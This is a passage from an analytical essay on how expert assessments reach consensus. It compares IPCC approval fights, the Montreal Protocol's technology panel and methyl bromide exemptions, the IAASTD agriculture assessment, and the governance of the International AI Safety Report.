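### Ice sheets and "least drama"

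Agreement on physical science had a drawback, seen most clearly in the 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised. The headline range was 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The previous report, in 2001, had given 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, so a hurried reader could have concluded that the worst case had become less severe.

The range left out any further acceleration in ice flow. Satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica flowing faster towards the sea, and the computer models of the time could not reproduce this. The report stated the omission and noted that the upper end would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with temperature. But newspapers and planners tend to copy a range without its caveats.

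In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued that this was part of a pattern, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate manner, and dramatic claims seem to violate all three. They therefore demand more evidence before accepting an alarming result than a mild one, and their assessments lean towards underestimates. The paper cited comparisons of earlier projections with later observations. For instance, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection was less than 2 millimetres a year.

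If the thesis is right, the problem comes partly from the scientists, and removing governments from the process would not solve it. The thesis also connects with inductive risk, because people who fear a false alarm more than a missed danger will behave this way, while a panel of insurers might make the opposite error.

Critics of the IPCC point to mistakes in the other direction. In 2007 a Working Group II chapter stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This was badly wrong, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. The first report projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade, but the planet warmed more slowly over the following decades, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than expected. Pielke complains that much of the literature on future damage relies on a scenario with implausibly high emissions.

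Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that over-prediction happens but thought it less frequent. Their evidence was a set of cases, not a random sample of projections, so it cannot establish how strong the tendency to under-predict is. Three of the four researchers had already criticised the handling of ice sheets, so that example is not fully independent support. The glacier mistake weakens their thesis less than it first appears to, and the temperature projection is a better counterexample. The glacier mistake was in a long regional chapter and never reached the summary, where the pressure to agree is greatest.

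The IPCC later agreed on how to report the ice-sheet problem, although its scientists still disagreed about the ice itself. Its 2021 report gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100, from a low end of 28 centimetres under very low emissions to a high end of 1.01 metres under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Governments approved that wording.

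### The price of a life in 1995

The 1995 report that found a discernible human influence also contained a chapter, led by the British economist David Pearce, on the costs of climate change. To add deaths to other damage, such as lost crops, the economists gave each death a monetary value. They took these values from studies of what people will pay for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $15 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life.

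Poor people have less to spend on safety, so the method gives their lives a lower value. The estimates behind the chapter put a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor one at roughly $100,000 to $150,000. Using such figures, the chapter reported that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost about 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output, with losses of 1 to 1.5 per cent of output in developed countries and 2 to 9 per cent in developing ones.

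An invented case shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose warming kills 20,000 people in rich countries and 80,000 in poor ones.

| Value of a death | Rich countries | Poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million and $150,000 | $30 billion | $12 billion | $42 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $30 billion | $120 billion | $150 billion |

If preventing these deaths would cost $100 billion, the policy fails on the first line and passes on the second, even though the number of deaths is the same in both.

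The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicised the figures, and developing countries protested. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the idea that the monetary value of a life should depend on the victim's income. Governments failed to agree on the summary in Geneva in July 1995 and finished it in Montreal in October.

The economists replied that they had reported what the studies found, as assessors are supposed to do. Pearce and his co-authors refused to adopt a common value based on the highest figure, and Pearce dissented from the summary. Governments could not rewrite the chapter, so the unequal values and the damage estimates stayed in it. In the summary, governments and the remaining authors wrote that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that the value of life has meaning beyond money.

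Both sides had a point, because the number was used to answer two questions. One is factual: a survey can estimate how much a farmer in Bangladesh will pay to avoid a risk. Whether that payment should measure how bad the farmer's death is, in a calculation that will guide the whole world, is a question of value. Those who wrote the chapter had agreed on an answer mainly because economists share a convention. This supports the fifth premise of the original argument, that experts may agree on a tradeoff because they had similar training.

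In 1997 Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and Pearce himself published a method for weighting losses by income, so that a dollar lost by a poor person counts for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. An assessor can now show a government how total damage changes with the weight, but the government still has to choose the weight.

### Income groups in 2014

The 1995 dispute was about the value economists had assigned to deaths. In Berlin in April 2014, governments fought over emissions data, which involved no such valuation.

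Working Group III's draft summary sorted countries by income into high, upper-middle, lower-middle and low groups. The figures showed that emissions had grown fastest since 2000 in upper-middle-income countries such as China, while rich countries still emitted much more per person. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, compared a leaked draft with the published version and found that governments had cut these categories, along with other paragraphs and figures. People close to the talks told the think tank that Saudi Arabia had objected, with support from other countries.

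They objected mainly to how the figures grouped countries. The 1992 UN climate convention had divided countries into two lists, developed and developing, and expected the developed ones to lead. Sorting countries into four income groups made some on the developing list look more like the rich ones, just as governments were preparing to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement. A delegate who accepted every number could still fear that the income groups would be written into a treaty.

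Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had also removed almost three quarters of the text summarising it. In his account, any sentence that made one government uncomfortable was at risk, and little survived except general statements.

The 16 chapters of the published full report still contained the emissions by income group and the discussion of treaties that governments had removed from the summary. But few people open the full report, and the summary was the document other governments were most likely to read. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, observes that the summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products, and that ministers repeat their sentences in speeches, as do the media.

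Some IPCC authors whose work suffered under the procedure still defended it. *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, argues that insulating scientists from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy. Governments partly own a text they have approved, which makes it hard for them to disown later. That is a strong reason to keep government approval for findings that governments are willing to accept. It is a weaker reason to keep it for material such as the income groups, which governments can delete instead of approving.

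### Four words in 2022

Much the same dispute arose eight years later, and O'Reilly and colleagues followed it closely. Working Group III had prepared a figure comparing current investment in cutting emissions with the investment needed, by sector, region and type of economy. The figure separated "developed" from "developing" countries. The United States opposed any such division because it wanted all countries to pursue similar action. China, which the figure placed among developing countries, wanted to keep the division.

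The authors tried to save the figure by removing its labels. China vetoed that version, and the United States would not accept the original. The co-chair dropped the figure from the summary, remarking that they were losing it "potentially because of four words". A few hours before the session closed, the United States unexpectedly accepted the figure but recorded its opposition to the categories. The summary had already lost the figure by then, but it remained in the technical summary and later appeared, in edited form, in the longer text of the Synthesis Report.

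Yet the words "developed" and "developing" remained elsewhere in the summary. A sentence can use both without specifying where China belongs, but a chart that adds up each group's investment has to put China in one of them. Governments had agreed on the words because this wording left the dispute open, as expected for tradeoffs under the original argument.

The physical and ecological findings were easier to agree on that year, but they were still disputed. In February, Working Group II proposed a passage on what would happen if warming passed 1.5°C for some decades and then fell back. China argued that there was too little evidence and that the passage gave special treatment to 1.5°C over 2°C, the other limit in the Paris Agreement. By the end, China was the only country still objecting. The co-chairs considered recording its dissent in a footnote, which participants dread because it shows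 a lack of consensus. Instead, the authors added caveats about limited evidence to one paragraph and changed a reference to 1.5°C into an example. The section's main finding, that passing 1.5°C would bring additional severe risks, kept the 1.5°C figure and its "high confidence" rating.

So the 1.5°C finding stayed in the summary with caveats, while the investment figure was dropped. The comparison isn't perfect, since China was isolated over 1.5°C, while two powerful countries opposed each other over the investment figure. But the authors also had less evidence to defend the investment figure with. They could justify the 1.5°C headline with studies of coral reefs or melting ice, but they couldn't use studies to settle whether China ought to count as a developing country.

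The length of the sessions fits this account as well.

| Summary | Result of the session |
|---|---|
| Physical science, 2021 | Finished on time, after some late drama |
| Impacts and adaptation, 2022 | Ran into an extra day |
| Mitigation, 2022 | Finished more than 40 hours late, and the text grew by a third |
| Synthesis, 2023 | Finished 49 hours late, after many delegates had gone home |

Approving the physical science was not always this easy. Tony Brenton, a British diplomat, recalled that Working Group I's first approval session, in 1990, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates on the podium shouting at each other. Three decades of evidence seem to have left less room for such arguments about the science, but discussions of who should act have not settled down in the same way.

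Governments do approve some text about solutions. In 2022 they approved a summary that discussed removing carbon dioxide from the air, with many caveats about the risks. They also approved the first mention of "sufficiency" policies, which reduce demand for energy and materials while protecting human wellbeing, and a footnote defining the term. Such passages describe options and their consequences, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend, without naming the countries that must adopt them.

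Treating every intervention as sabotage would also be unfair, because rich countries have more influence over the chapters, through their scientists and the studies those scientists publish. An author told O'Reilly and colleagues that developing countries speak up more at approval because they are less able to shape the report earlier. But long sessions disadvantage them too. When the synthesis session overran in 2023, the delegates who left before it ended were disproportionately from developing countries.

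### Does hearing about a consensus change minds?

All this effort assumes that agreement among scientists influences other people. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports the broadest test of that assumption. Researchers recruited 10,527 people online and divided them into three groups. The first group read an unrelated control message. The second read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The third read the same statement, plus another saying that 88 per cent of the experts surveyed consider climate change a crisis.

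Before reading anything, participants thought on average that about 85 per cent of scientists agreed. The table shows how much the 97 per cent message changed people's answers compared with the control group. Effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
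| Belief that human activity is the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

People corrected their view of what scientists think and shifted their own beliefs slightly. Their support for action hardly changed, and there was weak statistical evidence that the message had no effect on it. Adding the word "crisis" did not help. The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. These groups changed their estimates more than others did, partly because they started further from the right answer.

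This study does not demonstrate that consensus settles beliefs about facts without affecting choices, though a supporter of the original argument could read it that way. Beliefs moved by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, so any effect on support that worked through beliefs would have been tiny, even among people who shared the same values. The study also tested only one message, once, and some earlier studies, mostly American, did find effects on support.

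The sample is also limited, because participants came largely through social media, 68 per cent had a degree, and the national samples ranged from 634 people in Germany to nine in Lebanon. The experiment tested how members of the public respond to a percentage, whereas the IPCC writes mainly for officials, who may care more that their own government signed the text. The experiment is not evidence that a consensus will persuade people to accept the costs of acting on it.

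### The seventh report's timetable

Governments now disagree about when the IPCC should publish its three working-group reports. Many want all three out in time to inform the second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a summit in late 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later.

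Their stated reason is fairness. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reports that India, Saudi Arabia and China wanted a 2029 release to include more research from developing countries. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the bureau chose authors only in August 2025, so the earlier dates would leave less than three years for the work. Supporters of the earlier dates also appeal to fairness. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that both camps at an earlier session cited the need to include more people from developing countries. A Pacific island envoy called the delay a "travesty" because people there need the science to save lives.

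By October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates had reduced the possibilities to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under every option, the physical science report arrives by May 2028, before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June. The camps disagree mainly about the timing of the other two reports, which bear more directly on what countries should do and what help they need. Working Group II may need extra time because evidence from poor countries is thin, which would be a good scientific reason for delay. But a government that wanted to keep awkward findings about mitigation out of the stocktake would ask for the same dates, and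 would probably make the same arguments in public.

The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that at an earlier session in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that setting the dates is typically a procedural matter that governments do not negotiate. The deadlock also held up the budget, and the IPCC risked running short of money at the end of the year.

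Delegates met again online in the first week of December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they approved a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, saw encouraging signs of resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Skea had warned in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one report will now miss the stocktake.

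Authors also have more to read in each cycle. In the sixth assessment, more than 700 selected authors synthesised tens of thousands of articles into about 8,000 pages, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025). New studies keep appearing while governments argue over the schedule, so a slower timetable gives authors more time to cover older work but also adds new work to cover. AI tools could find and summarise papers much faster, but Buck and colleagues warn that a good summary is only part of what the IPCC produces, because hundreds of scientists and then governments also reach a shared understanding by arguing over the text.

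They imagine a future in which groups with their own agendas use AI to produce rival "shadow versions" from the same literature. Readers could also use AI to check how far a summary departs from its chapters, which would make a deletion like the one in 2014 easier to spot. The IPCC has to decide how much its own authors may use AI, and any comprehensive policy needs the agreement of all its member governments.

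## Ozone and agriculture: two assessments that included industry

Few IPCC authors work for companies. An AI panel could hardly do the same because, as Velasco and colleagues point out, most AI innovation happens in the private sector, and the UN's AI panel already includes company employees. Two older assessments included industry, with very different results. Company engineers have advised governments on replacing ozone-depleting chemicals since the late 1980s, and their advice has strongly influenced how fast governments tightened the rules. Major biotechnology companies left an assessment of world agriculture before it ended in 2008.

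### Three panels for one treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, which destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They also agreed to review the controls at least every four years. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, three panels of experts supply the evidence for these reviews. The Scientific Assessment Panel, with hundreds of scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel reports on how a thinner layer affects health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel) judges which substitutes work, what they cost and who still needs the old chemicals.

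The IPCC also divides its work three ways, but all its groups follow one procedure, whereas governments gave the technology panel its own rules. Under the current rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, about 20 members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or a company. They write their reports by consensus but must include minority views. They meet without observers, disclose jobs and shareholdings that might bias them, and may not recommend policy. Committees of about 20 specialists each do the detailed work in fields such as foams and refrigeration. Governments do not approve the reports' wording.

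### Engineers with a deadline

Earlier attempts to assess CFC substitutes had failed. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25 per cent, whatever the price. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent that year. Both had surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the academy's committee included a few of them. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, recounts this in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). He says supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's claims. Yet by the time he wrote, countries had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

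The people who organised the technology panel in late 1988 decided that companies had most of the knowledge they needed, so they recruited mainly from firms that used CFCs. Until 1990 they excluded CFC manufacturers, which negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction. Separate groups covered refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and examined one use at a time.

Companies took the unusual step of lending their best engineers to a panel that might tighten the rules on them, because the treaty had already ordered a 50 per cent cut and further cuts looked likely. The panel's groups had more specialists on each problem than the largest firm could assemble, and firms could cooperate there without breaking antitrust law. They also learned where the markets for substitutes were heading.

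Members might still have favoured their own products, so the organisers chose people for each group whose expertise overlapped but whose interests differed. A firm selling a new refrigerant wanted a fast transition, while a firm that would have to buy it wanted more time, and each knew enough to catch the other exaggerating. The panel often reported that countries could cut sooner and more deeply than people had believed. Those judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

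The method didn't always work. When members thought they could still block further controls, few companies took part seriously and the reports were weak. Members also withheld information when a judgement could make or ruin a particular firm.

Parson wanted climate policy to copy this panel, so he had a reason to stress its successes. But the IPCC report *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites several evaluations that agree the phase-out went faster and cost less than negotiators had expected. It is harder to know how much the panel contributed to that, since companies facing a legal limit would have looked for substitutes anyway.

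### Methyl bromide, from request to decision

The panel also advises governments on exemptions, where its members have had more trouble staying out of politics. Farmers use the gas methyl bromide to kill pests in soil before planting, and millers use it to fumigate buildings. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, except for uses that governments agreed were "critical". To get an exemption, a government had to show that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption. It also had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment and suited their crops and circumstances.

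Thirteen countries asked for a total of 17,002 tonnes for 2005, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of issues on the agenda* (2004). The United States asked for 9,921 tonnes, about 39 per cent of its consumption in 1991, the baseline year.

The panel's methyl bromide committee first sorted the requests into those it recommended, those it did not, and those it could not judge. In October 2003 it added a fourth category, "noted", for requests where an alternative existed but the government had given reasons why its growers could not use it, such as cost or slow registration of the new pesticide. About two thirds of the American tonnage fell into this category. This in effect left governments to decide how much hardship justified granting a request. The governments failed to agree in Nairobi that November and, at the panel's request, gave the committee until mid-February to sort the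 "noted" requests again.

The committee met in Los Angeles and recommended 5,698 of the 6,534 tonnes for the United States that it had previously noted but not recommended. In most of its changes to countries' requests, it assumed lower doses or plastic sheeting that keeps the gas in the soil. When its members could not verify a claim, they gave the government the benefit of the doubt.

Governments held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle the matter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2004) reports that the United States wanted exemptions lasting several years, while the European Community wanted governments to decide every year and the amounts to keep falling. The American draft, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III*, would have allowed 9,446 tonnes for 2005 and slightly less for each of the next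 two years. The two sides compromised by setting one limit on use and a lower one on new production and imports.

| Step | US methyl bromide for 2005 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Government's request, 2003 | 9,921 |
| Panel's recommendation, February 2004 | 8,942 |
| American draft decision, March 2004 | 9,446 |
| Agreed use, March 2004 | 8,942 |
| Limit on new production and imports | 7,659 |
| Remainder, to come from existing stocks | 1,283 |

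The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* divides the agreed use by product. Tomato growers received the most, at 2,865 tonnes, followed by strawberry growers with 1,834, while producers of smokehouse ham received 0.9. The exemption covered only 2005, as the Europeans had wanted, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3* allowed governments to add to it at their next meeting. According to American figures in *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, the final authorisation for 2005 was 37 per cent of the baseline, or roughly 9,400 tonnes. This was almost exactly the amount in the United States' March draft. American authorisations then fell every year, to about 17 per cent in 2009, though governments never refused more than a small part of what the United States requested. The committee was still reviewing countries' requests in 2024, as TEAP's *MBTOC Interim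 CUN Recommendations* (2024) shows.

The panel may not recommend policy, but it did recommend tonnages. It could do so because it took the criteria as given and worked out how much of each request met them. However, the criteria contained a value question. Suppose a strawberry grower earns $4,000 a hectare with methyl bromide and $2,500 with the best alternative. An economist can measure the $1,500 difference, but whether the alternative is "economically feasible" depends on how much income a grower should give up to protect the ozone layer. PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides, says environmentalists had warned that an economic test would lead to large exemptions.

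The panel saw this problem and told governments that, whatever they meant by economic viability, they had to settle separately who would bear the cost. Governments responded by asking the panel to assess feasibility using the requesting government's method. This spared the panel from choosing a standard but let the applicant choose it.

Giving the benefit of the doubt was also a value judgement, and an example of inductive risk. The committee considered refusing a grower who had no alternative worse than approving gas for a grower who had one. Many delegates objected, and the panel announced that in future governments would have to prove their case, which meant that the same evidence could justify approving fewer tonnes.

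Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that governments might now move part of the policy debate into the committee, because they had accepted so much of its advice. Lobbying had already begun. During the March meeting, California strawberry growers asked for a change to their allocation. The committee at first seemed to support them, but after the Europeans objected, it said delegates had misunderstood it.

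### Did the fixed goal make agreement possible?

By the time the technology panel began work, governments had decided that protecting the ozone layer was worth a large cut in CFCs. The engineers only had to say how to make the cut. The agreed-goal hypothesis is that they could reach a consensus on costs because politicians had already settled the tradeoff, which is the order Sarewitz recommends. The failed studies of 1979 support this hypothesis, since they concerned the same chemicals and drew on the same industry, but no treaty yet required anyone to stop using CFCs.

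A fixed goal can help by taking the argument about values off the agenda and by giving companies a selfish reason to find solutions. The panel produced weak reports when members expected to block further controls, which suggests that the selfish reason mattered a great deal. If so, a declaration that everyone supported but that bound nobody would not have had the same effect.

But since 1979, scientists had also discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and some manufacturers had come closer to having substitutes to sell. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that corporate strategy and technological change both shaped the treaty's rules and responded to them. Governments may therefore have chosen the goal partly because industry could reach it. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, recalls that some people later dismissed the treaty as an "easy victory"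 with no relevance to climate change.

Methyl bromide is a harder test. Governments had fixed a date for ending its use, and the panel considered one crop in one country at a time. The experts still agreed on recommendations, but their governments deadlocked for four months. The goal had an exception for critical uses that depended partly on whether alternatives were economically feasible, and this reopened a tradeoff that governments thought they had settled. Farmers were also harder to deal with than chemical companies because there were more of them and they were often louder.

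The treaty's fund for developing countries also separates estimating a cost from agreeing to pay it. The technology panel estimated that these countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). IISD, a research institute that follows the talks, reports that in July governments gave the panel further guidance for a supplementary report. In November they approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest figure. The gap does not mean donors thought the panel was wrong, because they can accept an estimate and still decline to pay it.

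### An assessment of world farming

The World Bank and the United Nations launched the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) after the Johannesburg summit of 2002, without a treaty. Sources describe its purpose differently. *Les semenciers se retirent de la lutte contre la faim* (Meunier, 2008) describes it as working out what sustainable agriculture could be. *IAASTD Report Calls for Radical Change in Agriculture* (2008), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, describes it as evaluating the relevance, quality and effectiveness of agricultural knowledge and technology. AgriBusiness Global's *CropLife International Responds To Report* describes it as finding out how well different technologies reduce hunger. A company could reasonably join for one of these purposes and later find that the assessment was pursuing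 another.

More than 400 experts worked on the assessment. About sixty people sat on its governing bureau, roughly half from governments and the rest from companies, farmers' and consumers' groups, campaigning organisations and international bodies. The founders hoped that people with opposed interests would accept a result they had helped to produce. Nature's *Deserting the hungry?* (2008) put the cost at $10 million over four years.

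The authors concluded that farming had to change radically to serve the poor and hungry and avoid environmental collapse. They favoured agroecology, which relies on ecological processes more than on bought chemicals, and criticised industrial agriculture. They were unenthusiastic about genetically modified crops. Adam (2008) reported in the Guardian that a draft emphasised the crops' risks and warned that they could cause problems for developing countries.

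### Why the companies left

Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest seed and pesticide companies, resigned from the project in October 2007, and the Guardian named BASF as a third company that had left. GM Freeze's *IAASTD don't be taken in by GM hype* reports that their trade association, CropLife International, wrote to the head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization on 26 October "to disassociate itself" from the project. The companies gave no public reasons at first. When the press covered the story in January 2008, CropLife called the withdrawal a "most reluctant decision".

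CropLife's complaint was partly about procedure. Meunier quotes the companies as worried about the project's direction and about authors failing to take proper account of their contributions. CropLife also objected to the conclusions, saying after the report came out that the authors had failed to recognise how much biotechnology and pesticides could raise yields. Deborah Keith of Syngenta, a former co-author of the biotechnology chapter, explained her departure in New Scientist.

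Another member of that chapter's original team of five replied in GMWatch's *The row over the IAASTD report* that the companies' statements showed how hard it is to give up "strongly-held and profitable beliefs". Supporters of the assessment wrote in Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD* that the companies had helped choose the lead scientists whose advice they now rejected. Nature's editors, who had no stake in the text, also thought the companies were wrong to leave.

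The reply about how the scientists were chosen is a strong answer to the charge that the process was rigged, but not to the charge that the authors neglected evidence, because fairly chosen authors can still overlook things. The companies had a lot of evidence to offer. Monsanto and Syngenta were each spending about $800 million a year on agricultural research, according to IPBES's *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, while the 15 public research centres of the CGIAR network together spent less than $500 million. But the companies also had more to lose than anyone from a lukewarm assessment of their products. By resigning, they gave up the chance to include a minority view in the text.

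At the final session in April 2008, the United States, Canada and Australia declined to sign. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report* says that the three still called the assessment a "valuable and important contribution", and that they objected mainly to its treatment of genetic engineering, of industrial farming compared with small farms, and of trade. Velasco and colleagues therefore go a little too far in saying that these countries rejected the assessment, which they attribute to economic interests and entrenched policies. All three countries export a lot of food, which fits the explanation based on economic interests, but their officials may also have sincerely believed that trade and biotechnology help the poor.

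### Why the outcomes differed

The contrast between CFCs and farming has several possible explanations. Methyl bromide helps to distinguish between these explanations, because it resembled CFCs in some ways and farming in others.

| | CFCs | Methyl bromide | IAASTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed by treaty | Fixed by treaty, except for "critical" uses | Less hunger and poverty, with no targets |
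| Question | Does a substitute work for this use? | Does one work for this crop, here, at a bearable cost? | How should farming develop? |
| Substitutes | Arrived quickly, and companies could sell them | Existed for most uses, but growers disputed them | No agreed replacement for industrial farming |
| Main losers | Users who had to switch, and makers without a substitute | Growers with foreign competitors | Seed and pesticide companies, food exporters |
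| Outcome | Experts agreed and governments mostly followed | Experts agreed, governments deadlocked and then compromised | Companies left, three governments did not sign |

The methyl bromide dispute shows that governments can disagree even with a fixed goal and narrow questions. Those conditions may still be enough for experts to agree, since the experts reached a judgement on all but 243 of the 15,731 tonnes that governments had requested and not withdrawn.

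The debate over genetically modified crops also supports the view that consensus is easier on narrow questions. Scientists eventually agreed about the safety of approved crops, but the IAASTD had to judge whether the crops would help poor farmers, which also depends on who owns the seeds, what they cost and what else a government could do with the money. On a question that broad, both the evidence and people's values can conflict.

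The companies' incentives best explain the withdrawal. A firm that left the ozone panel would still have had to stop using CFCs, and would have lost the panel's help in doing so. Monsanto faced no new limits as a result of the IAASTD, so it had little to lose by leaving, while staying would have put its name to a report that might hurt its sales. The firms on the ozone panel also had conflicting interests and corrected one another, whereas the big biotechnology companies all wanted a more favorable assessment of genetic engineering and could leave together.

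These explanations overlap, and two assessments, even with methyl bromide as a partial third, are too few to say how much each one matters. They do show that industry members don't always corrupt an assessment, since those on the ozone panel often supported faster cuts, and that including companies doesn't ensure they will accept the result. A better test would be an assessment with a binding goal but no foreseeable substitutes, or a broad one in which no company had much to lose. The IPCC's work on cutting emissions, at least as Parson described it in 2002, can't separate the explanations. Few binding limits existed, the questions were broad and hardly anyone from industry took part, so any of the three could explain why the results were vague.

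## The International AI Safety Report: experts write, governments advise

A single government can keep a sentence out of an IPCC summary, but none can do so with the International AI Safety Report, because its chair makes the final decisions on the text. If government approval makes assessments vague about tradeoffs, experts who control the text should write about them more directly. In practice, the report's writers name tradeoffs openly but rarely say how to settle them.

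### Who controls the text

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). A press release from the UK government names the IPCC as an inspiration for them, but they leave out line-by-line approval. Together with the review stages of the 2026 edition, they produce this procedure:

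1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
3. The writers draft the text and outside specialists comment on it. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a fuller version.
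4. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides.
5. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can record their view in a footnote or an appendix.

Officials wrote the rules for the first report, and the 2026 edition still divides the work the same way. Its 33 writers, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

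Britain still has a large practical role. The secretariat is based in its AI Security Institute, and the UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing it until countries choose a permanent international home. Bengio has written that Britain accepted the scientists' "complete independence", but the project depends on one government's support.

The panel's experts come from government and industry as well as universities. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed professors, France's national coordinator for AI, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and the chief technology officer of Sony. Governments therefore advise partly through their own officials, who can argue for a change but cannot insist on it.

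There are options between a veto and mere advice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council amend an AI panel's text by a two-thirds vote on each change. If the 32 countries and organisations behind the 2026 Safety Report had used that rule, 22 of them could have changed a sentence and 11 could have blocked a change. No single government could have done either, but a large bloc could have overruled the scientists, which the Safety Report's rules do not allow.

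### How the writers record disagreement

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It attributed many disagreements about risk to different expectations about what society would do to limit that risk. This is more useful than only saying that experts disagree, because a minister can see which assumption to question.

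The interim version also had a page near the end headed "Differing views". Neither of the two full editions has such a section, though a dissenter could still have used a footnote. The contributors also describe their disagreement more mildly now. In 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", and in 2026 that they "differ on some points". Better evidence, a narrower scope or more tactful drafting might explain the change.

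### From the interim version to the 2026 edition

The project produced five publications in 21 months.

| Publication | Content |
|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 experts on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 experts, with more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify |
| First update, October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risks |
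| Second update, November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Over 100 experts on "emerging risks", using evidence published before December 2025 |

Work on the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published the following month, OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

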